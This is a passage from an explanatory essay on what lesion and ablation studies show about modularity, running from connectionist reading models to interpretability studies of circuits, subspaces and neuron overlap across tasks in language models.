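Both types of word pass through both places, so neither place is a module for one type. In the previous section's terms, each is specialised to some degree, but that doesn't make it separable. A researcher who deleted a supposed "abstract word circuit" would also damage the network's only route for reading concrete words.

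### Why larger networks behave differently

Also in 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater defended a version of the traditional inference. They argued that damage to a fully distributed network, in which every unit makes only a small contribution, can produce single dissociations but not double ones.

Bullinaria's later simulations show why. One network had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, and learned many regular items, which all followed a rule, and a few irregular ones. Each output unit adds up its inputs, and counts as correct if the total is above 2.2 when the answer is 1, or below −2.2 when it is 0. Regular items reinforce one another during training, so their totals end up further from these thresholds. Damage spread over the network shrinks all the totals towards zero. For example, if a regular item has a total of 10 and an irregular one a total of 5, damage that leaves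 40% of each gives 4 and 2, and only the irregular item falls below 2.2. Removing units, removing connections and scaling down all the weights had much the same effect, so irregular items were always lost first.

Small networks can break this pattern by accident. Suppose an output's total of 3 comes from contributions of 6, −4 and 1. Removing the first leaves −3, which reverses the answer. If the total instead comes from 100 contributions of 0.03, removing ten of them leaves 2.7. Bullinaria found many single contributions larger than the total they fed into with 30 hidden units, but very few with 100. Early models by Wood (1978) and Sartori (1988) had shown double dissociations without modules, but Bullinaria and Chater found that such effects disappeared in larger networks. In the small ones, individual neurons had in effect been acting as modules. Avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds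 of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result and doesn't claim that it also disappears with size. He attributes the disagreement to the meaning of "module", since Plaut's lesions were in two places that contribute differently to the two types of word. That seems right, but if a double dissociation shows only that two places contribute differently, it doesn't establish the separability that step 3 of the argument from recurrence requires.

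The rule about distributed networks also has an exception. Bullinaria trained a network with irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, so that the effects of frequency and regularity opposed each other. Light damage then mostly affected regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections also took effect at different rates. With carefully chosen amounts of each, one type of damage impaired regular items more and the other impaired irregular items more, which is a full double dissociation in a network without modules. Bullinaria asks whether such a balance is natural, but notes that languages tend to keep irregular words only if they are common, so the two factors do oppose each other in real languages.

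### A best explanation, not a proof

These counterexamples refute the claim that double dissociations logically entail modules, but Davies argues that few psychologists ever made that claim. Teuber did call double dissociation necessary for "conclusive proof", but in practice neuropsychologists ask which theory best explains the evidence, as other scientists do. On this view, models like Plaut's are valuable because they add rival explanations, and any claim about modules has to explain the evidence better than these do.

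How hard it is to rule out rival explanations of a double dissociation depends on what "separate modules" means. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines a person who can eat peanuts but is allergic to prawns, and another with the opposite allergy. One system digests both foods, with only a few chemical details differing, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that there are two systems. Two tasks can likewise share all their machinery except for one tiny component each, and damage to those components can produce a double dissociation as extreme as we like.

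The components needn't even be exclusive to one task. Chater's other example is a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who have blisters on different parts of the hand. Each can still do the other's event, although both events use the same hand and nearly the whole body.

A double dissociation in a network is good evidence that each of two tasks depends on some part of the network more than the other task does, but it shows little about how much of the rest of the network they share. For example, closing strings and counting brackets could each depend on a different attention head while both rely on the same quote detector. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to ablate the suspected shared parts too.

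### When no dissociation appears

Failing to find a dissociation is weak evidence in the other direction. The researcher may have removed the wrong kind of part. The mixed neurons that correlation failed to match are an example. Neuron 1 has activation (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 has (a − b)/√2. The rest of the network reads a along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2, which recovers both exactly. If a is 3 and b is 1, removing different parts has these effects:

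| Part removed | Reading of a | Reading of b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 erases a and leaves b untouched, and removing the other direction does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though neither neuron is specialised. Removing either neuron corrupts both quantities, so someone who ablates neurons one at a time will wrongly conclude that a and b are inseparable.

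Two distinct parts can also fail to dissociate because one depends on the other's output. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed eight heads that attend to the previous token, and the model's accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.05% to zero. The induction heads were intact but had lost their input. A researcher who damaged only the earlier heads would see both functions fail. Damaging only the induction heads might reveal a dissociation in one direction, but not a double dissociation, because induction can't work without the earlier stage.

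### Looking for modules in subspaces

The two-neuron example raises the possibility that many networks have modules which tests on neurons miss. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such modules systematically. They distinguish three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before:

- Unit-level modularity means that two computations use different neurons.
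- Orthogonal modularity means that they use different subspaces after a suitable rotation. The two-neuron network is modular in this sense.
- Linear modularity means that a reversible linear map can separate them, even if it has to stretch or skew the space. A limit on the stretching keeps the map from becoming extreme.

To see how the last two differ, suppose a lies along (1, 0) and b along (0.6, 0.8), so neuron 1 has activation a + 0.6b and neuron 2 has 0.8b. These directions aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can put a and b on separate axes. Removing neuron 2 erases b but also disrupts a, because subtracting the 0.6b from neuron 1 requires neuron 2. But a linear map can calculate a as neuron 1 minus 0.75 times neuron 2, and b as 1.25 times neuron 2. We can then set either to zero and convert back to neuron activations without affecting the other.

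At each level, the method learns a map Q that turns an activation vector h into

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block is meant for task A, the second for task B, and the third for everything else. In recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout could predict the correct answers for task A from z_A and for task B from z_B. They then tested the blocks by ablation. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, converted back and let the network continue.

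They summarised the results in a double dissociation index. This is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. For example, they trained networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
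|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. The index can nominally reach 1, but each judgement has only two possible answers. If ablation can do no worse than reduce the network to guessing, the maximum here is about 0.37, so 0.28 is a strong dissociation.

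This separation appeared across ten training runs, but only with linear maps. Removing units or perpendicular subspaces gave an index near zero. The last row of the table shows that the rest of the network matters to both judgements. Much like Chater's example of the digestive system, the network has two specialised parts and a good deal of shared machinery.

### Eleven tasks in one network

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units, each network on 11 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. They concentrated on two that have little in common. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

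Yang and colleagues (2019) had found that whether such networks look modular depends on the function each unit applies to its input. Units form clusters that specialise in different tasks when the function is softplus, which gives only positive outputs, but not when it is tanh, which gives outputs between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues found the same difference by measuring how much each unit's activation varied during each task. They called a unit specialised if the difference between its two variances was more than half of their sum, so a unit with variances of 4 and 1 counts (3/5) but one with 2 and 1 does not (1/3). By this standard, 74% of softplus units were specialised for Anti or DM1, compared with 30% of tanh units.

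Ablation gave the following values of the index:

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the most specialised units did so much unintended damage that the index was zero. A learned search for better sets of units raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the space first raised it to 0.37, and using a general linear map instead raised it to 0.47. So a network that looks non-modular when we test its units can still have separable parts, if we count subspaces as parts.

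The 0.47 is the best result across all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching that Saha and colleagues tried, so a typical setting would do worse. The optimisation also doesn't always find the best solution, so these values are only lower bounds on how separable the tasks are. In the softplus network, it found a linear score of 0.70 and an orthogonal score of 0.73, even though every rotation is also a linear map and the best linear score therefore can't be lower than the best orthogonal one.

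The result also depends heavily on the pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with two variants that need most of the same computation. One adds a delay between the stimuli, and the other adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to. Even with the best linear map, the index was at most 0.05 in either network. The same network is modular with respect to Anti and DM1 but not with respect to DM1 and its variants, so it makes little sense to ask whether a network is modular without naming the tasks.

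### What rests on ablation and what on retrieval

Saha and colleagues also report that vision models have separate subspaces for content and style, and language models for syntax and meaning. Their abstract describes these as dissociations "under subspace ablation", but the tests measured retrieval. The researchers ablated only the recurrent networks in the sense used here, where they measured how the network performed afterwards.

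The vision experiment combined 100 scenes with 100 painting styles, so every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. It then identified each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, same-style images were 16 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and same-content images were about five times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With perpendicular subspaces the ratios were about 7 and 2.6, and with sets of neurons both were close to 1. The main exception was the ResNet family of image classifiers, where none of the methods separated style well.

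The language experiment tested whether each subspace could find sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same grammar as "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting". In Pythia-410M, the meaning subspace was about 6% as successful as the syntax subspace at placing a grammatical match first. The syntax subspace was about a third as successful as the meaning subspace for matches in meaning.

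These results show that the two kinds of information are easy to separate, but they don't show that the models use them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted each property, and it explained about three quarters of that property's variation. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Testing only retrieval or prediction would have made both directions look important.

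The linear maps raise a further problem for retrieval, because some of them stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. A direction stretched that much can dominate the distances between images even if the original model hardly responds to it. This can't explain the whole result, because rotations don't stretch anything and still separated content from style fairly well. But it is a reason to prefer the orthogonal figures when asking how the model itself organises this information. The missing experiment, which Saha and colleagues recommend, is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

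### Could the method create the modules it finds?

In a layer with 256 units, a learned linear map has 65,536 adjustable numbers, which might be enough to let it divide almost any network into two convenient parts. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways.

For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. New maps trained on shuffled answers had an index of 0.01. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce a dissociation in these networks.

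They didn't run these two controls on the 11-task networks, where the best evidence comes from the pairs of related tasks. The same method, with the same freedom to choose the best setting, found almost nothing that separated those pairs. This also counts against a less obvious explanation, which is that the network receives a constant signal identifying the current task, and removing the activity that carries Anti's signal might disable Anti even if everything else were shared. DM1 and its delayed version have different signals too, so removing the activity that carries one of those signals should have separated them, but it didn't.

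For vision, training on random labels lowered the retrieval ratios to about 1. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category. The method failed, as it should have, because anything that identifies the image also identifies the digit.

These controls make it unlikely that the method finds modules where none exist, but they don't show that the network itself uses the subspaces as working parts. The method saves the map every 100 rounds of training and keeps the version with the best score on an estimate of how much damage each block does to its own task. This is a sensible way to look for a dissociation, but it means the index measures how well the best available split separates the tasks. Step 3 requires only that such a split exists. A claim about mechanism would also require an explanation of how the network computes what each subspace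 contains.

### Redundancy and compensation

All of these tests assume that a part's importance shows when we remove it, but redundancy can hide that importance. In the run of Xu's small model that relied on four heads in the first layer, the model recalled the code word 84.3% of the time. Removing the heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, so anyone who tested them only singly would have dismissed at least two. Those drops add up to 36.6 points, but removing all four heads at once lowered accuracy by 69.2 points.

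Floor effects can have a similar result. With those four heads gone, accuracy was 15.1%, and removing the other 12 heads in the layer as well lowered it only to 12.9%. Xu concluded that the 12 contribute essentially nothing to recall. But there was hardly any accuracy left to lose, so removing the 12 while leaving the four in place would be a better test.

That test could also supply the missing half of a double dissociation. Xu describes the four heads as doing mostly recall and not general prediction, and removing them raised the model's loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. But removing four control heads from the same layer raised it to 1.80 and left recall intact. This is only a single dissociation, because the two removals differed in their effect on recall but harmed ordinary prediction about equally. The case for a separable recall circuit would be much stronger if removing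 the other 12 heads badly damaged ordinary prediction and spared recall.

Compensation is harder to deal with because it changes what the remaining parts do. Chater's example is a person who writes on a blackboard and picks fruit, using the legs and the right hand for both. If the right hand is injured, the person can't write but can still pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured, the person can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair. This is a double dissociation even though both tasks normally use the same limbs, and it arises entirely because the tasks have different back-up strategies.

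A network can compensate for damage without retraining. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 Small identifies who received the drink in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found "backup name-mover" heads that take over when the researchers ablate the usual ones. Freezing the weights prevents new learning but doesn't guarantee premise 3, because later components still respond to the altered activations and may do things they don't do in the intact network.

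### Which random parts to compare with

Researchers who compare a circuit with randomly chosen parts of the same size often draw only one random set. Xu checked how much this matters by repeating the draw for three models with about a billion active parameters. The models had to complete a repeated pair of random tokens, and each random set contained as many attention heads from each layer as the suspected induction circuit.

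| Model | Intact accuracy | After removing the original random set | Range over eight new random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 0.65% to 28.30% |

In Pythia 1B, removing one set of random heads made the model about nine times as accurate, and removing another made it about a sixth as accurate, leaving accuracy at 0.65%. Removing the 11 heads of the suspected circuit took accuracy to zero. The circuit would look barely more important than random heads if compared with the second set, but like the only thing that made the task possible if compared with the first. Xu looked for a consistent mechanism behind the large increases but didn't find one.

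All nine sets came from the same trained model, so differences in training seed can't explain this variation. Plaut had noticed a similar problem in his reading network, where individual lesions of equal size had different effects, and he saw it as a difficulty for theories built on single patients. Xu recommends using at least five random sets when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign. But one set can have an ordinary effect in a model where the next would not, so a researcher who draws only one may not know that more are needed.

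## Shared and separate machinery across tasks in language models

In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues trained on 11 tasks, whether a network looked modular depended on which two tasks they compared. Language models perform far more tasks, and researchers who trace several of a model's abilities often find the same components. A component that matters for many tasks may be a dedicated part with a general job, such as an induction head, which is useful wherever text repeats. It may also have no single job, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Step 3 of the argument from recurrence requires a dedicated part, but researchers can't tell which kind a component is from a list of the tasks that use it.

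### A general job or no single job

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to specify the general job and test what it implies. Suppose that removing one attention head makes a model worse at completing surnames, reusing variable names in code and continuing lists. If the proposed job is induction, removing the head should hurt predictions only where there is something earlier in the text to copy. For example, it should hurt the prediction after "Mr" if "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier, but not if the name is new.

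Activation patching is a more demanding test. The researcher takes the head's output from a point where the word to copy is "Dursley" and inserts it while the model is completing a line of code. If the head only copies, "Dursley" should become more likely there too. If the head does unrelated things in prose and in code, the patch should have no such predictable effect, and the damage to each task will need a separate explanation. A head could also perform two functions along separate directions of its output, in which case the whole head would fail these tests, though each direction might pass them.

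### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave an early example of reuse in GPT-2 Medium, where the circuits for two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The other, Colored Objects, was to read a list of objects with their colours and give the colour of one of them.

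GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Merullo and his co-authors then adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the circuit would behave more like the one for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence of shared machinery than the overlap between the two circuits, because they used what they knew about one task to choose which heads to change for the other.

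*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 78% figure rests on one search per task and compares whole heads without looking at the connections between them. Two circuits with 10 heads and 30 connections each could use the same 10 heads but share only 6 connections. Their overlap would then be 100% for heads but 11% for connections (6 shared out of 54 distinct connections).

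Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe a case of reuse in a larger model, Llama-2 7B. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that attention heads identified for induction alone retained more than 90% of the model's accuracy on several steps of a chain of reasoning, including steps that look quite different from copying. We would expect this result if the heads were a dedicated component with a general function.

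### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate machinery on a much larger scale. They chose 46 tasks from four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network in the human brain. The language tasks include subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. The physical tasks include judging whether a rubber duck floats, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels after winning a competition. They tested six open-weight models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

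Every item is a minimal pair, two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". The researchers gave each MLP neuron a score,

(z_original − z_alternative) × g,

where the z's are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and g is the gradient, which estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. A neuron with activations of 2 and 0.5 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.45. One with an activation of 3 on both prompts scores 0, however strongly it influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

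They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Then, for each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they ran the model on one task and set the other task's top neurons to the values they would have on the alternative prompt. For example, while the model computes 132 − 129, they set the top neurons for subject–verb agreement to the values those neurons would have for 130 − 129. If those neurons matter for subtraction, the answer should shift from 3 towards 1.

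| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

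Over all pairs, the overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. The intervention lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. Each of the six models showed both differences. The evidence is weakest for the social domain, where accuracy didn't fall significantly more on social tasks than on the others (p = 0.07 and 0.15 for the two directions of the comparison).

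Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 12.9% share only about 23% of their neurons, so most of the top neurons differ from task to task even within a domain. The 3.0% overlap between tasks in different domains is small, but two random lists of this length would overlap by only about 0.05%. Random lists are a crude baseline because some neurons probably matter for almost any answer, but tasks in different domains clearly don't use wholly separate neurons.

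### How much the neuron lists leave out

The separation is sharpest for the few highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. They note that longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance would give only about 2.6% here. In Qwen2.5-32B, intervening on the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. Disabling that many neurons to remove a whole ability would do considerable damage elsewhere.

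The size of the effect also depends on the intervention. Values from the alternative prompt push the model towards a particular wrong answer, which is harsher than removing information. In the same model, setting the neurons to their average values lowered performance within formal reasoning by 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 for the misleading values. The drops were 6.2 and 19.6 points for language, and 1.8 and 14.9 for physical reasoning. Using average values still did more damage within a domain than to other domains, but the model could do most of each task without these neurons, so they are only a specialised part of its machinery.

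The minimal pairs also limit the method, because a component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero even if the task depends on it. For 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, that could include whatever recognises the minus sign. Switching to average values doesn't solve this, because it only affects neurons that the score has already selected. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt and didn't score attention heads, although Merullo's group found two tasks sharing heads. Han and colleagues' method identifies neurons that carry the decisive difference between two answers. Domains can use separate neurons for this and still share much of the earlier reading and retrieval.

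The opposite deficits are, in effect, double dissociations, so they can't settle how much machinery the domains share.

### Wording, ability and the comparison with the brain

Tasks in one domain tend to have similar wording, and all seven physical tasks that Han and colleagues wrote use one template. To check whether wording explains the result, they sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and again by each of several measures of prompt similarity. They scored each grouping against the four domains on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. Among the measures of prompt similarity, the one that compares the meanings of whole sentences scored highest, at 0.39, and the others scored between 0.04 and 0.36.

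In a regression that controlled for wording, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap. The coefficient was 0.14 with the sentence measure and 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder measures, so similarity of meaning probably explains much but not all of the effect.

These controls compare the tasks' questions but not their answers. Many late MLP neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, so two tasks might use the same neurons because both have numbers as answers. That can't be the whole explanation either, because arithmetic in symbols and arithmetic in words used the same neurons despite having different answer tokens.

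GPT-2 Small, another control, handles most of the language tasks but answered both prompts correctly in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both. Its tasks still overlapped more within domains than between them, but the difference almost disappeared without the language tasks. The datasets alone therefore don't produce the four groups. Han and colleagues conclude that the organisation depends on a model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 Small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a model of intermediate size and ability would be a better test.

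Han and colleagues claim more broadly that language models mirror the human brain in how they divide up tasks. In the models, tasks share neurons if they rely on the same brain network in humans, and mostly don't otherwise. One theory holds that brains specialise to save energy by activating fewer neurons. Training doesn't penalise a language model for activating neurons, so Han and colleagues argue that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that specialisation prevents different computations from interfering with each other.

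The study includes no brain recordings. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to networks from earlier research, and they say that many of the tasks have never been tested in people. They also compare models with the brain only at the level of four broad domains, so a model could match the brain's division of labour without sharing any of its circuits. The argument about energy seems sound, but it rules out one explanation for the separation without establishing another. They didn't test whether interference is the cause, for example by training models with more or less of it. The six models are all transformers trained on large collections of human text, so their results aren't six independent confirmations.

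### Calculation and grammar

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied only two domains but controlled the tasks more tightly. They tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given the same calculation in digits and in words, as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". In other prompts, they only had to spell out the same expressions. In a third pair of tasks, on structure, they had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence.

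For each task, they scored the connections between components and kept the top 2.5% as its circuit. They then tested how well one task's circuit could do another task. The connections in the circuit carried their normal signals, and all the others carried signals from a corrupted prompt with a different answer. The result is

(m_mixed − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the corrupted one. If m is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 0.8 in the mixed run, the score is 4.8/8, or 0.6. Where Han and colleagues asked whether tasks need certain neurons, this test asks whether certain connections are enough.

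The scores for Qwen3-8B show both separation and sharing. Each row is a circuit and each column a task.

| Circuit found for | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement | Parsing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
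| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The circuit for calculations written in digits does almost as well on calculations written in words as the circuit for words does, and the reverse is also true. The calculation circuits are useless for agreement.

The separation is less complete in the other direction, because the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation and the calculation circuit itself scores only 0.60. Even so, in the example with preferences of 4 and −4, a score of 0.24 corresponds to −2.1, so the model would still favour the wrong answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small number of influential connections serve many tasks, and they warn that circuits with little overlap may still not be independent.

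The circuit for spelling out scores 0.48 on calculation, although spelling out requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues think the circuit contains surplus connections, since spelling out probably needs fewer than 2.5% of connections. When they used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on spelling out, its score on calculation was lower.

The same circuit also does fairly well at parsing sentences. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the reverse task, turning words into digits, scores 1.14 on sentence parsing, compared with 1.26 for the parsing circuit itself. Converting an expression and naming a word from a sentence both involve reproducing part of the prompt. If that is why the circuits transfer, a general copying mechanism is used in both mathematical and language tasks.

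A shared mechanism for structure is harder to find. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for parsing expressions scored 0.14 on parsing sentences, and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions. The circuit for calculating in digits scored 0.36 on parsing expressions, while the circuit for parsing expressions scored 0.57. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models calculate with a collection of shortcuts rather than by first parsing the expression, as a person would. If so, calculation and grammar might be separate because the models calculate differently from people, which would make the resemblance to the brain less informative.

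### Where the results conflict

The choice of tasks and units could account for much of the difference between the 78% overlap across two tasks and the 3.0% overlap across domains. The tasks involving names and coloured objects both require the model to retrieve the right item from a short text. Merullo's group compared attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384, while Han and colleagues compared the highest-scoring of more than a million MLP neurons. Two tasks could easily share most of their heads but few of their top neurons.

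Findings conflict on how much machinery grammar tasks share. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared circuits for formal tasks, which concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Formal circuits overlapped little with functional circuits or with each other. The two groups separated more clearly when the researchers tested how well each circuit could do the other tasks. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that language tasks overlap nearly ten times as much with each other as with anything else.

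Part of this conflict comes from how the results are described, because an overlap of 9.9% is large compared with 1.0% but still small. The tasks also differ. Three of the eight language tasks in the study by Han and colleagues test agreement between a noun and words like "this" or "these", and two more, subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, also depend on singular and plural. Pairs among these five tasks account for 10 of the 28 possible pairs and probably raise the average overlap.

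Kisako and colleagues tested a more varied set of three tasks from Hanna's study and got results closer to his. In Qwen3-8B, the subject–verb circuit scored 0.48 on choosing "he" or "she", but the pronoun circuit scored only 0.22 on subject–verb agreement. A circuit for naming categories, as in "roses, and other flowers", scored below 0.1 on both tasks. There is good evidence for machinery that handles singular and plural in many constructions, but much less evidence for a single part that handles language in general.

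Kisako and colleagues found calculation and grammar largely separate even in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so this separation doesn't require a very large model. The finer division among physical, social and formal reasoning might require one, but the evidence comes only from models with at least 24 billion parameters and from GPT-2 Small, which can't do the tasks.

### Does each kind of input have its own circuit?

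Researchers can also keep the task fixed and vary the input. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this by giving five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task suited to induction heads. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and then had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to very common. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

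The circuits were found with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time as long as the model's predictions hardly change. Three runs per condition and model, each with fresh examples, produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from different frequency bands shared fewer connections than circuits from the same band. With only one search per band, a reader would naturally conclude that rare and common words have separate circuits.

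The repeated searches make this doubtful. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 38.5% between two searches on the same band and 36.6% between searches on different bands. Most of the apparent difference between bands therefore comes from variation between searches. The table compares connections that ACDC selected for only one condition with a core selected for all five.

| Parameters | One-condition connections found in all three searches | Core connections found in all three searches | Circuit accuracy kept by the core alone |
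|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1% | 82% | 71% |
| 160 million | 1% | 71% | 67% |
| 410 million | 1% | 60% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 1% | 59% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 1% | 57% | 14% |

Between 87% and 93% of the one-condition connections appeared in only one of the three searches. The core was much more stable, but in the larger models it wasn't enough to do the task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that ACDC had found in three or four of the five conditions, the larger set closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The stability figures apply only to the strict core, so the connections that the searches reliably found are not the same set as those that suffice for the task.

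The circuits also worked on words from other frequency bands. In the largest model, accuracy averaged 88% on the band that produced the circuit and 86% on the others. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation.

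They suggest that the circuits probably differ because of redundancy. If two routes through the network can each perform the task, ACDC may remove either one, and a slight change in the examples can change which one it removes. The resulting circuits look different even though the model hasn't changed.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the text or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the ten models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule got about 58% of the other rule's items right, where random guessing between the two possible answers would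 get 50%.

A claim that a type of input or a task has its own circuit therefore needs two comparisons. The circuit should differ more from circuits for other inputs or tasks than from a second circuit for the same one, and it should do worse on the others. Han and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues both made the second, more important comparison by testing whether parts found for one task matter for another. Repeating the search for a single task on fresh examples would show how much overlap to expect when the machinery is the same, which would give a baseline for figures like 12.9% and 3.0%.

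Tests of a circuit must also keep only its selected connections, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the strict core of the largest model this way, its accuracy rose by 85 percentage points, because the unselected connections produced most of that accuracy. Comparing whole heads can therefore make an incomplete circuit look sufficient and two different circuits look the same.

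None of this rules out differences inside a shared component. ACDC keeps or removes each connection as a whole, even though a connection can carry one feature for rare words and another for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a possible example from Franco and colleagues (2026), who studied sentences like the one about Mary and John. When the wording changed, a head that copies the right name kept that role but carried different signals.

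## From universal to innate in the study of the mind

Step 4 of the argument from recurrence infers what was there beforehand from what always develops, an inference with a long history in the study of the mind. Nearly everyone learns a language, recognises faces and expects a hidden object to go on existing. Nativists think that many such abilities depend on unlearned structure specific to each domain. Empiricists think that experience and a few general ways of learning are enough. Both sides can accept that an ability is universal and still disagree about what explains it.

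### Locke, Leibniz and the spear

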